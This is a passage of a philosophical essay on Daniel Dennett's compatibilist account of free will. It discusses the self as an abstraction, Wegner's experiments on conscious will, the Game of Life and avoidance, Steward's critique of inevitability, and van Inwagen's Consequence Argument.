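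Dennett argued that a fictional character doesn't need a real self as its author. He imagined a machine that writes novels without understanding anything, including one that begins, "Call me Gilbert." He then imagined the machine on wheels, with a camera, and supposed that Gilbert's adventures matched the robot's. If you hit the robot with a baseball bat, someone like you soon hits Gilbert in the story. If the robot gets stuck in a closet, it calls for help, and when you let it out, it sends you a thank-you note signed "Gilbert." No part of the robot is Gilbert, but we would very naturally interpret the robot's behavior as his. Dennett thought that human brains produce selves in a similar way, with no self already inside to write the story.

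Dennett found some support in patients whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the fibers that connect the two halves of the brain. If such a patient feels a pencil in a closed bag with her left hand, the information goes to the right half of her brain, but the left half usually controls speech, so she may be unable to name the object. Some patients got around this by pressing the pencil's point into their palm. Pain signals go to both halves, so the left half had a hint that the object was sharp and could start guessing. The right half could signal a correct guess with a smile. An onlooker would have seen one person working out what was in the bag. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga suspected that ordinary brains also achieve their unity with tricks like this, and Dennett agreed, although the patients may have learned the trick only because of the surgery.

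### Can a fiction decide anything?

The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker criticized Dennett's view that the self is a fiction. One reason to be uneasy about this view is that fictional characters don't do anything in the real world. Sherlock Holmes never caught a real murderer, and if the woman's self is a character in a story, it is hard to see how it could have accepted a real job.

In *Artifactual selves*, Dennett (2016) replied that Baker had overlooked the kind of fiction theorists use. The Equator, for example, is not an illusion, although sailors who cross it find no line in the water. He thought selves are abstractions like dollars, poems and software, which are not made of any material but need material things to carry them.

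This is a good answer to the charge that selves are illusions, but it doesn't show that selves can act. The Equator does not heat the tropics. Gravity keeps a lamp upright by pulling on all its parts, and the lamp's center of gravity adds no further force. If the comparison is right, the whole living person who compared the salaries and thought about her father accepted the job, not the character at the center of her story. Dennett's view is easiest to defend if we say that the person decides, and that her self is a pattern we find in what she does. He did not always speak this way. In *Freedom Evolves* he described the self as spread over the brain, which is true of the processes that produce a decision but is odd to say of an abstraction.

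Ismael (2006) argued in *Saving the Baby* that the story affects a person's behavior as well as summarizing it, and compared a person to a ship that steers by a map. The crew use instrument readings to mark the ship's position on the map. A computer compares this position with the destination and chooses a course, and the crew carry out its orders without knowing where they are. No captain sees everything, but the ship would sail the wrong way if someone marked its position wrongly.

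Dennett often compared the brain to a termite colony, which builds an elaborate mound although each termite only goes about its own business. The colony has no map that includes itself. Ismael thinks people are more like a ship steered with a map that shows its own position, and that our maps include our pasts as well as our surroundings, which is why we can keep promises and carry out plans that take years. She found passages in which Dennett agreed with this but could not reconcile them with what he wrote about termites. His account of free will requires people to have this kind of map of themselves. If a woman turns down a job because she remembers a promise to her father and thinks of herself as someone who keeps her word, her story about herself has helped determine what she does.

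Dennett's account of how selves originated also gives the story a function. In *The Self as a Responding—and Responsible—Artifact* (2003), he argued that the illusion of a single, unified self evolved in creatures that communicate, and so can respond to requests and to questions about what they have decided and done. Someone whose neighbors ask "Why did you do that?" or "Will you help tomorrow?" needs to keep track of what she has done and what she intends, which an animal that never has to explain itself has little reason to do. The simplest way to keep track is to treat it all as the work of one agent.

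In his 1992 paper, Dennett adapted a story from the psychologist Julian Jaynes about how talking to others might have led to conscious thought. In the story, our ancestors habitually asked for help when they were stuck. One day, one of them asked a question when nobody else was there, heard it, and found himself answering. One part of his brain had passed a problem to another part by way of his mouth and ears. People later learned to do this silently. Dennett admitted that this was speculation, and it would be very hard to test. But the general idea helps explain why the ability to answer questions matters for freedom. Someone who can say what she is about to do, and why, can also listen to an objection and change her mind.

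### Making yourself small

Dennett thought that people feel threatened by the causes of their actions because they imagine themselves as much smaller than they are. In *Who are you*, the blogger Gerwitz (2003) quotes *Freedom Evolves*: "If you make yourself really small, you can externalize virtually everything."

If the woman were only a point in her brain that watches what goes on and gives the orders, her affection for her father, her interest in the work and her skill at comparing salaries would all be outside her. If they settled the choice, something other than the woman would have settled it. Without them she would have nothing to choose with, because a point has no values or memories of its own and could be independent of everything around it only by choosing for no reason.

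Dennett instead described the self as spread across the brain and over time. On this view, the woman's affection and interests are parts of her, so when they affect the outcome, she is making up her mind. Her decision can include the whole week she spent thinking about the offers, and even her earlier efforts to become less timid. So for Dennett, the woman made the decision, because she is the whole system that made it.

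It isn't obvious how much of a person the self should include. Gerwitz asks why Dennett should draw the line between the brain and the rest of the body. And not everything in the brain seems to count as part of the self. An epileptic seizure starts in the brain, but nobody thinks that a man who has one has decided to shake.

Dennett (2017), in *Reflections on Sam Harris' "Free Will"*, gave an example that suggests what counts as part of the agent. When he thanked somebody from force of habit, he was unaware of the brain events that made him say it, but he still counted it as a free action because he would have overridden the habit if he had had a reason to. The man with the seizure would have gone on shaking however good his reasons for stopping. For the purposes of free will, the habit is part of the agent because he can correct it when he has reason to, and its location in the brain matters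 much less.

Unconscious bias is a harder case. In *Experience and Autonomy*, Tom Clark discusses research suggesting that many people discriminate by age, sex or ethnic group without realizing it. Suppose a manager sincerely believes in fairness but ranks older applicants lower. Clark would say that the manager is still the one acting, since a person is more than the values he endorses, but that he is less autonomous than he thinks. He can gain some control by learning about the bias and, for example, asking a colleague to remove dates of birth from the applications. Clark considers such unconscious influences a much greater threat to autonomy than brain activity that comes just before a simple choice. Dennett's larger self doesn't make these influences harmless, but it does mean that the manager can't blame the bias on somebody else.

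### Wegner's borrowed arms

Wegner based his claim that conscious will is an illusion on more than Libet's results. In *Self is Magic*, Wegner (2006) argued that we never directly perceive a thought causing an action. We infer that it did, most likely when the thought came just before the action, fits it, and there is no other obvious cause. If you think about turning on a lamp and your hand then goes to the switch, the movement feels deliberate, but if you were thinking about a cookie, it may feel automatic or even a little alien.

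Wegner and two colleagues tested this in 2004. A participant wore a robe in front of a mirror and kept her own arms at her sides. A helper stood behind her and put gloved arms through the robe, so that in the mirror they looked like the participant's. Both wore headphones. The helper heard instructions for 32 movements, such as snapping the fingers of the right hand or waving hello with both hands, and carried them out. Some participants heard the instructions too, while others heard nothing.

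The participants who heard the instructions reported feeling more control over the arms, though not complete control. In fact, they had no control at all. In another experiment, the researchers varied the timing of the instructions. Participants felt more control if they heard each instruction a few seconds before the movement or just before it, but not if they heard it afterwards.

This is good evidence that the feeling of control depends partly on inference that can go wrong. It fits Dennett's idea that people learn what they are doing partly by interpreting themselves. But Wegner drew the much larger conclusion that in ordinary actions, too, unconscious processes produce both the movement and the thought that comes before it, and that we wrongly believe the thought caused the movement.

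Nahmias (2002), in *When consciousness matters*, reviewed the evidence in Wegner's book *The Illusion of Conscious Will* and found that it did not show that conscious willing plays no part in causing action. Wegner had collected many cases in which the feeling of willing and the action occur separately, such as when people move the pointer on a Ouija board without feeling that they are doing so. Nahmias replied that even if each sometimes occurs without the other, the willing may still help to cause the action when they occur together. In the experiment with the robe, for example, the participant's thoughts did not move the arms, but the helper heard an instruction to wave, understood it and waved. The results do not suggest that the helper's understanding was irrelevant.

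In *Yes, We Have Conscious Will*, Sharlow also points out that feeling that you are willing something is different from willing it. A mistaken feeling shows only that a person can be wrong about what she has willed. Sharlow adds that Wegner himself accepted that the feeling is often correct.

Dennett accepted much of Wegner's evidence but objected to how he described it. Wegner sometimes wrote as if people inhabit their bodies and receive simplified reports about what the machinery is doing. Dennett asked who this inhabitant was. If Wegner was assuming an inner person who reads the reports, he still had to explain that person's intelligence.

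Wegner and Dennett agreed on more than their slogans suggest. Wegner proposed that thoughts about our coming actions evolved as previews we can share with others, like the turn signals on a car. If an angry man in a bar says he is about to hit you with a pool cue, you can back away, and both of you may avoid a fight. Wegner conceded that a system that predicted its own actions accurately enough would be indistinguishable from one that intended them. But if the man's warning makes you back away, and he then puts down the cue, his conscious thought has affected what he does. Wegner's proposal closely resembles Dennett's suggestion that selves arose in creatures that answer questions about their actions. Wegner concluded that the illusion of freedom had evolved, while Dennett thought these abilities were a large part of freedom itself.

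### Morris's objection

The philosopher Stephen Morris doubts that Dennett can rescue free will by enlarging the self. Morris describes two men in parallel worlds who have consciously formed the same plan to rob a bank. As they stand outside, unconscious brain activity makes one go in and the other go home. Morris thinks that neither man acts freely, because their conscious wills produced only the general plan. He uses the case against Nahmias, but it also tests Dennett's view. Dennett could say that whether the men acted freely depends on what the unconscious activity was doing. If the second man turned back because he had noticed a guard, or because he couldn't stop thinking about his children, he responded to a reason and the decision was his. If a random disturbance in his brain turned him around, Morris's verdict seems right.

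Morris's main objection concerns basic desert. He thinks that when people want a wrongdoer to get the punishment he deserves, they want to hold to account a conscious boss who gives the orders. Dennett defends free will by denying that this boss exists, and in Morris's view he thereby gives up the only thing that could have deserved the punishment. Dennett can still justify punishment that improves people's behavior, but so can those who deny free will. Morris concludes that Dennett's disagreement with them is merely verbal and that he has unwittingly conceded the argument. Morris points out that Dennett himself wrote in *Freedom Evolves* that a determinist who denied free will but accepted Dennett's moral outlook would differ from him only in terminology.

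Morris is right that a larger self does not by itself justify making anyone suffer. But Dennett probably lost nothing by giving up the inner decider. Suppose the brain did contain a conscious decider, and causes from before its birth had fixed every decision it made. Anyone who thinks determinism rules out deserving to suffer would say that this decider didn't deserve to suffer either. The difficulty comes from determinism, so it arises however large or small the self is.

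Morris prefers Nahmias's approach, which uses evidence to argue that conscious thoughts help cause actions, but he thinks most of the evidence supports Wegner. He relies heavily on Libet's and Soon's experiments. Later work by Schurger, Maoz and their colleagues has substantially weakened that evidence, so Nahmias's position now looks much stronger than Morris allowed. A compatibilist can also combine the two approaches and say that conscious thoughts affect what we do and that the unconscious processes around them are ours too.

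### Dennett and Harris

Sam Harris, an American writer trained in neuroscience, argued in his book *Free Will* that free will is an illusion. Dennett wrote a long, critical review, and Harris replied in *The Marionette's Lament* (2014). They agreed that earlier states of the universe and its laws determine what people do, and that any contribution from chance is irrelevant to free will. They also agreed that people can plan, respond to reasons and improve their self-control, and that psychopaths differ from people with normal moral abilities. Harris also rejected the inner self, saying that the ordinary sense of self is an illusion, like free will.

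In his book, Harris said that he had not consciously chosen coffee over tea, because events in his brain that he couldn't inspect or influence had made the choice for him. Dennett complained that Harris "shrinks the me to a dimensionless point." Harris can influence those events, though not at the moment they take effect. Once a serve is on its way, a tennis player can't deliberate about whether to return it with a lob or a hard backhand, but her stroke is still voluntary, and she controls it indirectly through practice. In the same way, Harris could have resolved last month to drink less coffee.

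Harris also wrote that he, as the conscious witness of his experience, no more starts events in his prefrontal cortex than he makes his heart beat. Dennett suggested replacing the witness with "my brain." The sentence would then mean that Harris's brain can't start events in one of its own parts, which is obviously false. Harris's original sentence seemed plausible only because it treated his prefrontal cortex as separate from him.

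Harris answered that Dennett had misread him. He agreed that the whole brain makes a person who she is, but said his claim was about experience. Most people, he argued, feel that they are the conscious source of their thoughts and actions, and they would be disturbed to learn that causes they cannot feel or foresee produce everything they think. Harris thought it didn't help to tell them that those causes are "also me." He compared Dennett to someone who comforts believers in Atlantis by telling them that it exists and is really Sicily, even though Sicily never sank beneath the sea.

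Dennett compared free will to the sun. People once thought the sun went around the Earth, and when they learned that it didn't, they corrected their idea of the sun rather than concluding that it didn't exist. Harris replied that free will is like the sun's supposed journey around the Earth, which really was an illusion. These comparisons can't settle much, because each man chose one that assumes his own view of which beliefs about free will are essential. Dennett also cited a survey in which 60 to 80 percent of people gave answers that fit compatibilism, but Harris thought many of them hadn't understood what determinism implies.

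Harris is probably right that many people feel they are the conscious source of their thoughts. But it is hard to say what would make this feeling accurate. To choose a thought before it occurred to her, the woman would already have to be thinking it. Nobody could do this in any possible world, so neither determinism nor the brain has taken the ability away from us. Harris could accept this, since he thinks the popular idea of free will makes no sense. Dennett thought we could give up the idea without losing anything worth wanting. If the woman intends to go abroad because of her thoughts about which job is better, he would call this "the very epitome of freedom."

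### Do the two theories stand or fall together?

Dennett's view of free will does not follow from his theory of consciousness, and it could be true even if that theory is false. Harris rejects the inner self but still denies that we have free will. Others defend freedom or responsibility without Dennett's theory of consciousness. Nahmias and the compatibilist Sharlow both answer Wegner without relying on the Multiple Drafts model. Clark leaves open whether experience is identical to any brain process. He bases responsibility on abilities such as foresight, flexibility and learning from mistakes, and says that we would have to hold a sophisticated enough robot responsible whether or not it had experiences.

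Many people see unconscious processes as a threat to free will because they assume that anything that begins before they are aware of it must be done by something other than themselves. Dennett's theory gives us a reason to reject that assumption. But he still needs evidence from psychology and neuroscience that these processes respond to reasons and that conscious deliberation affects them.

The theory does not reduce the threat from determinism. Dennett spreads the self over the brain and over time, so many causes of the woman's decision, such as her fondness for her father and her long effort to become less timid, count as part of her. But her self still cannot include the causes from before she was born. Harris asks us to imagine the first moment when a four-year-old gains a little control over her behavior. Genes and surroundings that she did not choose determine when this happens and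 how much control she gets, and everything she later does to improve herself starts from there.

Dennett accepted that a person's history, traced back far enough, leads to conditions she was just lucky or unlucky to be born with. He thought this rules out only "Ultimate" responsibility, which would require her to have created herself, and that nobody should want anything so incoherent. He may be right, but this is an argument about what responsibility requires, and it would be no stronger or weaker if the brain had a Cartesian Theater.

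## Does determinism make everything that happens inevitable?

Dennett thought that an event can be determined without being inevitable. He thought people confuse the two when they argue that, because the causes of the woman's choice go back to before she was born, she was always going to take the job abroad and her week of thinking made no difference. In *Pulling Our Own Strings*, a Reason interview about *Freedom Evolves*, he said that if the book accomplished one thing, he wanted it to break the "bad habit" of putting the two together. His main tool was a toy universe so simple that anyone can check that it is deterministic.

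### The Game of Life

The British mathematician John Horton Conway invented this universe, called the Game of Life, and Martin Gardner made it famous in a magazine column in 1970. It has no players and nobody wins. It consists of a grid of square cells, like a checkerboard, and at any moment each cell is either on or off. Every cell has eight neighbors, four that share a side with it and four that touch it at a corner. Time passes in ticks, and all the cells change together. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gives the rule:

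- If exactly two of a cell's neighbors are on, the cell stays as it is.
- If exactly three are on, the cell will be on at the next tick, whatever it was before.
- Otherwise, the cell will be off.

Suppose three cells in a horizontal row are on and everything else is off. The middle cell has two neighbors that are on, so it stays on. The cells at the ends have only one each, so they turn off. The cells just above and below the middle one each touch all three, so they turn on. Every other empty cell touches at most two of the three and stays off. The row is now a column, and at the next tick it turns back into a row for the same reasons. It will keep alternating between the two unless something runs into it.

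If the three cells form an L instead, each touches the other two, so all three stay on. The empty cell in the crook of the L also touches all three, so it turns on and completes a square. Each cell in the square now has three neighbors that are on, and no cell outside touches more than two, so the square never changes.

The Life world is deterministic. The rule is its entire physics and involves no chance or hidden information, so anyone who knows which cells are on at one tick can work out every later tick.

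### Gliders, eaters and real patterns

Some patterns do more than flash or sit still. Here are five cells over four ticks, with # for a cell that is on:

```
Start      Tick 1     Tick 2     Tick 3     Tick 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
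```

After four ticks the original shape is back, one cell lower and one cell to the right. Enthusiasts call it a glider, and it travels diagonally across the grid until it meets something. If it hits another small pattern called an eater, a bridge of cells forms between them. At the next tick the bridge dies of overcrowding, along with part of each pattern. The eater then returns to its old shape, while the rest of the glider disappears. The process takes four ticks.

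Conway's rule contains no reference to gliders, eaters or motion, and the cells never move. Yet it is natural to say that a single glider crossed the grid and that there was one fewer glider after it met the eater. Runestone Academy's *Realism*, a textbook chapter, answers the objection that gliders aren't real because they are only patterns and don't even stay in the same cells from one tick to the next. It replies that hurricanes are only patterns of air flow, and that people aren't made up of the same cells over time either.

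Dennett wanted a test for when a pattern is real. He printed frames of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternated between ten black dots and ten white ones, which made five black squares, and random errors then changed some of the dots. You could send somebody a frame by listing the color of every dot, which takes 900 bits. But if only nine dots are wrong, it takes far fewer bits to describe the squares and list the exceptions. Each exception takes about ten bits, so the list takes about ninety. If half the dots are wrong, describing the squares saves nothing.

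Dennett counted a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone ever thinks of that description. Several patterns can meet this standard in the same data. One person might bet on the next dot using a simple pattern and accept that he will often be wrong, while another uses a complicated pattern and makes fewer mistakes. Both could get rich, and Dennett saw no need to decide which of them had found the real pattern.

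Gliders easily pass this test. To predict where a glider will be in 400 ticks, you can count 100 cells down and 100 to the right instead of applying the rule to every cell 400 times. There is a small risk that debris will hit the glider on the way. This shortcut saves much more work for larger patterns. People have proved that a Life pattern could do anything a computer can, including play chess. The writer William Poundstone estimated that one such pattern, which could also copy itself, would need about ten trillion cells. If each cell were a millimeter wide, the screen would be about three kilometers across. An observer who realized that the pattern was playing chess could often predict what it would do by working out White's best move, instead of following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks.

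Dennett thought we are in the same position with people. If you throw a brick at someone, you can be fairly sure he will duck, because you know he will see it and won't want it to hit him. Nobody could make that prediction by following the light from the brick to his eye and then every signal from there to his muscles. So by Dennett's test, his wish to avoid the brick is as real as a glider, even if wishes don't appear in fundamental physics.

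The same reasoning answers the hunch that a whole can't be freer than its parts, which Dennett calls the "very backbone of resistance to determinism" (quoted in Brincker 2015, *Evolution Beyond Determinism*). Cells in the Life world can't move, but gliders made of them can, so a whole can do things its parts can't. Brincker objects that toy worlds like this one have a bottom layer of simple parts because somebody designed them that way, and that nature may not have one. This is a fair warning against taking the Life world as a picture of ours. But Dennett used it to show what determinism does and doesn't imply, and a single deterministic world, even an imaginary one, is enough for that.

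### Avoiders in a deterministic world

People who build Life patterns want them to last. A grid of a million by a million cells has 2 to the power of a trillion possible starting positions, far too many to try at random, so builders think about what gliders, eaters and other patterns can do. They may put an eater where it will stop incoming gliders, or use parts that can repair themselves. Some patterns therefore survive dangers that would destroy others, which Dennett described as the beginning of avoidance. The builders supply the foresight here, but he argued that evolution can produce creatures that detect and avoid harm without a designer.

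Steward (2006), in *Determinism and Inevitability*, sets out the argument that Dennett based on these examples. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Some deterministic worlds contain avoiders, which avoid harms.
2. So in some deterministic worlds, there are things that something avoids.
3. Whatever something avoids is avoidable or, in Dennett's word, "evitable."
4. So in some deterministic worlds, not everything is inevitable.
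5. So determinism does not imply inevitability.

In *Why would Mother Nature bother*, published in the London Review of Books, the philosopher Jerry Fodor attacked the idea of avoidance behind the opening premise. Dennett had said that evolution produces more and more of something that "looks for all the world like avoidance," and Fodor thought that looking like avoidance was all Dennett's theory required. On Fodor's reading, Dennett counted something as an agent whenever we can predict it by treating it as one. Fodor held that whether he himself was an agent depended on what caused his behavior, not on anyone's predictions. He also complained that Dennett had shown only that we are free from one perspective and determined from another, when people want to be free without qualification.

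Dennett's test for real patterns answers part of this complaint. A glider exists, and an eater will stop it, whether or not anyone is watching. But it isn't obvious that a pattern in someone's behavior amounts to an actual desire, and Millhouse (2021) notes that it remains unclear how far Dennett's account commits him to the reality of beliefs and desires. Millhouse proposes a stricter test, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having a given pattern. If the pattern is really there, a short computer program should be able to do the interpreting. This would rule out patterns that someone can find only by reading the data in a very contrived way.

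The premise requires only that some deterministic world contains real avoiders, and these could be people even if eaters don't qualify. Fodor believed that people act on their beliefs and desires "whether or not determinism is true." So he had no reason to deny that a man in a deterministic world could duck because he wanted to avoid a brick, though he objected to calling the man free. The premise also doesn't rely on Dennett's theory of consciousness, since someone who believes in qualia can accept that people duck.

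### The ball that was never going to hit

Dennett has an imaginary critic, Conrad, raise the best-known objection. Conrad says that real avoidance means changing something that was going to happen into something that doesn't happen. This never happens in the Life world. If an eater stops a glider at tick 500, the starting position had already determined that the glider would get no farther.

Dennett replied with an example from baseball. A pitcher throws a ball at your head, and you see it and duck. You have clearly avoided the ball. But if the world is deterministic, the ball was never going to hit you, because the light bouncing off it was going to make you duck. If Conrad were right, you would not have avoided it.

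Part of the difficulty is that "going to" has two meanings. If you dodge a ball, we can say it was going to hit you, meaning that it would have hit you if you had stayed where you were. We can also say it was going to miss, given everything that affected the outcome, including your reflexes. When we say that someone avoided a ball, we normally mean only that it would have hit them if they had stayed where they were, and that can be true even if determinism is true.

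Conrad might insist that real avoidance has to change the outcome. *MAR 10*, a set of Gonzaga University course notes on *Freedom Evolves*, gives Dennett's answer that we can change only outcomes we anticipate. This is a good answer, because nobody could change the actual outcome in any world. If the ball misses you, a miss is the actual outcome, even if you ducked by pure chance. The outcome you changed is the one that would have happened if you had done nothing.

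A batter can also choose not to duck and let the ball hit him, because the rules then allow him to go to first base. Malik (2003), in *From the Vaults*, uses this example to explain why Dennett thought that the batter's own wishes matter. The chain of causes may go back to the beginning of the universe, but it runs through what the batter wants at that moment. Malik suspects that people who already think freedom and determinism are compatible will applaud this argument, while others will think Dennett went wrong long before this point. He is probably right about how people react, but we can say more exactly where the argument goes wrong.

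### What is supposed to be avoidable?

The British philosopher Helen Steward granted for the sake of argument that there are avoiders in the Life world. She thought the problem was that the conclusion can mean two different things.

Suppose a glider is heading for a delicate pattern, but an eater stops it and the pattern survives. Something has avoided a collision. On the most natural reading, Dennett offers this collision as something that was not inevitable, which would refute the claim that everything is inevitable in a deterministic world. But the collision never happened, and incompatibilists claim only that everything that *happens* is inevitable if determinism is true. So if this is what Dennett's conclusion means, it is true, but incompatibilists already agree with it.

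To contradict incompatibilists, Dennett has to show that something that did happen, such as the pattern's survival, was not inevitable. Steward therefore offers a more sophisticated version of the argument with two extra premises. The first is that if something is avoidable, it could have happened. The second is that if a collision could have happened, then the pattern's survival, which happened instead, was not inevitable.

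This version needs an explanation of how the collision could have happened in a world with only one physically possible future. Dennett's answer was that when we ask what could have happened, we should usually consider worlds slightly different from our own, and not only worlds exactly like it. The collision was possible in the sense that the glider might have got through if the eater had been a few cells to the left.

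Steward replies that "inevitable" must then have two senses as well, since calling an outcome inevitable means roughly that nothing else was possible. The pattern's survival was not inevitable if we allow small changes to the starting position, but it was inevitable if we keep the starting position exactly as it was, because only one future was then possible. This follows from the definition of determinism that Dennett himself used. In Dennett's book, Conrad feels that everything in a determined world must be inevitable in some sense, and Dennett challenges him to say what that sense is, which Steward thinks is very easy to do.

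Dennett seems to have hoped that the origin of the word would rule out Steward's second sense. "Inevitable" comes from a word for avoiding, so he asked, "Inevitable by whom?" Nothing is unavoidable for the universe, because it isn't an agent and has no interest in avoiding anything. But at least some creatures in a deterministic world can avoid things, because some are plainly better at it than others.

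Steward answers that words don't have to keep their original meanings. "Impossible" comes from a verb meaning "to be able," yet we can call an event impossible without thinking of anyone who is unable to do it. Likewise, we can say that things in the Life world were bound to go as they did. This seems right. The incompatibilist's meaning is clear, and if Dennett objects to the word "inevitable," she can say "bound to happen" instead and still have the same worry.

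Steward also draws a stronger conclusion, that Dennett must either deny that there is real avoidance in the Life world or accept that an avoidable event may be one that could never have happened. She thinks the choice is largely a matter of terminology. This conclusion depends on her separate criticism of how Dennett understood "could have." Her point about the two senses of "inevitable" doesn't depend on that criticism, and it is enough to show that Dennett's argument doesn't prove its unqualified conclusion.

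### Does the other sense matter?

Dennett's best reply is to accept that everything in a deterministic world is inevitable in Steward's second sense, but deny that this is anything to fear. In that sense, it is inevitable that the eater stops the glider, but without the eater it would have been just as inevitable that the glider smashed the pattern. Calling an outcome inevitable in this sense only restates that the world is deterministic, and doesn't distinguish a well-protected pattern from a defenseless one. Someone who wants to protect her pattern needs to know what would happen if the eater were somewhere else.

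In *Natural Freedom*, his reply to three critics of the book, Dennett granted that we can define kinds of free will that determinism rules out, but argued that they don't matter.

Steward complains that Dennett didn't explain in *Freedom Evolves* why determinism shouldn't worry us. People who fear that it takes away their freedom want to know what they could have done in the situation they were actually in, and they may not be comforted to hear that they could have acted differently if things had been slightly different. The American philosopher John Martin Fischer (2003) has a similar complaint. He agrees with Dennett that people could be morally responsible in a deterministic world, and that responsibility depends on a kind of sensitivity to reasons. But he points out that when we think we have several paths open to us, we imagine them all branching off from the same past. A benefit on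 one of those paths is relevant to our decision only if we can "get there from here." Determinism appears to rule out such branching, and Fischer thinks Dennett shouldn't dismiss that loss as uninteresting.

Dennett's reply is most convincing for someone who is deciding what to do. The woman with two job offers doesn't know the complete state of the world, so she can't work out which choice is determined. She has to compare what would happen if she went with what would happen if she stayed, and determinism doesn't prevent her from doing that. The reply is less convincing when she looks back on her choice, or when somebody blames her for it. She may then want to know whether the other path was open to her, with her past exactly as it was, and she can't learn that from the avoidance argument.

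### Determinism is not fatalism

Even if the argument doesn't settle that question, it shows that determinism is different from fatalism, the idea that certain things will happen whatever we do. Dennett told Reason that fatalism is "determinism with you left out." If the woman were fated to move abroad, she would end up there even if she turned the job down. If her move was merely determined, it happened because she accepted the job, and she accepted it because of what she knew and wanted.

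The interviewer asked whether President Kennedy's assassination was always going to happen, ever since the Big Bang. Dennett said it wasn't, because nothing guaranteed that it would happen regardless of what people did. If Kennedy had overslept, for example, it would not have happened the way it did. An incompatibilist will answer that if determinism is true, the early universe and the laws of nature guaranteed that he wouldn't oversleep. Both points are correct. If the early universe guaranteed the assassination, it did so only through people's actions.

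Even if determinism is true, you may recover from an illness only because you call a doctor, so determinism gives you no reason to think that the call is useless. According to an old argument for doing nothing, if you are going to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you aren't, a doctor won't help, so there is no point in calling one. This argument overlooks the possibility that your recovery depends on the call.

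Mistakes like this can do harm in medicine. In a favorable review, *Informavores have choices* (2003), the psychiatrist Michael Rutter finds Dennett convincing on this point and gives the example of phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder that can severely damage a child's brain. Once doctors understood how the disorder works, they could prevent most of the damage with a special diet, so it would be a mistake to think that a child with the genes for it is doomed. The doctors succeeded because the causes were reliable. Similarly, people with inherited short sight can wear glasses.

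Whether you can avoid something depends on what you can find out in time and what you can do about it, not on whether it was determined. Dennett pointed out that if a bolt of lightning struck without any cause that could have warned you, you couldn't dodge it, so it would be inevitable for you even though nothing had determined it. But you may easily avoid a ball whose path is fully determined, as long as you can see it coming.

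Avoiding harm is much less than most people mean by freedom. Logos' *Daniel Dennett’s Choice*, a critical review of the book, doubts that this ability could ever be enough to make anyone responsible for their actions. A thermostat can achieve a goal in a range of circumstances, but the goal isn't its own. The objection is right about simple avoiders, and Dennett didn't think that eaters or bacteria are responsible for anything. He used them to show that a deterministic world can contain creatures whose actions affect what happens to them. He needed further arguments to show that some of those creatures are free.

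## Could a determined agent have done otherwise?

Even if a creature in a deterministic world can avoid harm, the woman with two job offers may still have been unable to turn down the one she took. Many philosophers think she chose freely only if she could have turned it down. In *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, the American philosopher Peter van Inwagen recalls that teachers in the 1960s introduced the term "free will" by saying that to do something freely is to do it when you could have done otherwise. He also gave the best-known argument that nobody in a deterministic world could have done otherwise.

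### The Consequence Argument

Van Inwagen set out to prove this in *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism*, and philosophers now call his reasoning the Consequence Argument. It is a precise version of the worry that the woman had no control over the distant past or the laws of nature, which together determined what she would do.

The version that philosophers discuss most uses a few symbols. Let P₀ be a complete description of the world at some moment before people existed, let L be the laws of nature, and let P be any truth about what somebody does, such as that the woman takes the job abroad. ⊃ means "if … then," and □ means that what follows is true in every possible world. Van Inwagen added the symbol N, where "Np" means that p is true and that no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether p is true.

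The argument needs two rules:

- Rule Alpha: from □p, infer Np. If something has to be true, nobody has a choice about it. For example, nobody has a choice about whether two and two make four.
- Rule Beta: from N(p ⊃ q) and Np, infer Nq. If nobody has a choice about p, and nobody has a choice about the fact that p leads to q, then nobody has a choice about q.

Beta sounds right in ordinary cases. If nobody can stop an asteroid from hitting an island, and nobody can change the fact that the impact will destroy the island's forest, then nobody can save the forest.

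*When the Will is Free* sets out the argument in seven lines:

1. □((P₀ & L) ⊃ P), which follows from determinism
2. □(P₀ ⊃ (L ⊃ P)), from 1 by ordinary logic
3. N(P₀ ⊃ (L ⊃ P)), from 2 by Alpha
4. NP₀, a premise
5. N(L ⊃ P), from 3 and 4 by Beta
6. NL, a premise
7. NP, from 5 and 6 by Beta

In words, the distant past and the laws together guarantee that the woman goes abroad, and nobody has a choice about the fact that they guarantee it. Nobody has a choice about the distant past, so nobody has a choice about whether the laws lead to her going. Nobody has a choice about the laws either, so nobody, including the woman, has ever had a choice about whether she goes. The same reasoning applies to everything anyone has ever done.

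### Which step do compatibilists reject?

Botting (2014) says in *Consequence Arguments* that compatibilists have mostly attacked Beta. Many held that a person could have done something else if she would have done it had she chosen to. On this view, the woman has no choice about the distant past, because choosing a different past would have had no effect. But she does have a choice about going abroad, because she would have stayed if she had chosen to. So Beta leads from true premises to a false conclusion, and must fail. Incompatibilists reply that Beta is more plausible than this account of "could." Botting thinks the argument therefore doesn't advance either side.

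McKenna argues in *A timid response to the consequence argument* that Beta lacks good support, because the examples that don't already assume incompatibilism are not enough to establish it. For example, compatibilists agree that we have no control over the asteroid, but we can't infer from that case whether Beta also holds for actions that people choose after thinking about them.

In 1996 the philosophers Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a more technical problem. Suppose that nobody tosses a certain coin, although you could have. The coin does not land heads, and you have no choice about that, since you can't make a coin land heads. For the same reason, you have no choice about its not landing tails. Alpha and Beta together imply that you have no choice about its landing neither heads nor tails. But you do have a choice about that, because you could have tossed it.

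Van Inwagen accepted the counterexample and changed the meaning of N. On his new definition, you have a choice about a truth if you could have done something and, had you done it, that truth *might* have been false. So you do have a choice about whether the coin lands heads, and the counterexample no longer works. The change doesn't affect the compatibilist's original complaint about Beta.

A few critics reject a premise instead. Botting discusses Joseph Campbell, who denies that if an event is in the past, nobody ever had a choice about it. A drunk driver may have no choice about whether he will kill someone once he is on the road, but he had one when he started drinking. Van Inwagen's premise avoids this objection because it is about a time before there were people. Campbell replies that determinism does not guarantee that there was such a time. This may be a good objection to the claim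 that determinism rules out free will in every possible world, but it doesn't help us, because our world did have a time before people.

### Austin's putt

Christopher Taylor and Dennett thought, in *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?* (2010; earlier version 2002), that incompatibilists had misunderstood possibility. They wanted to clarify what we mean when we say that something could have happened.

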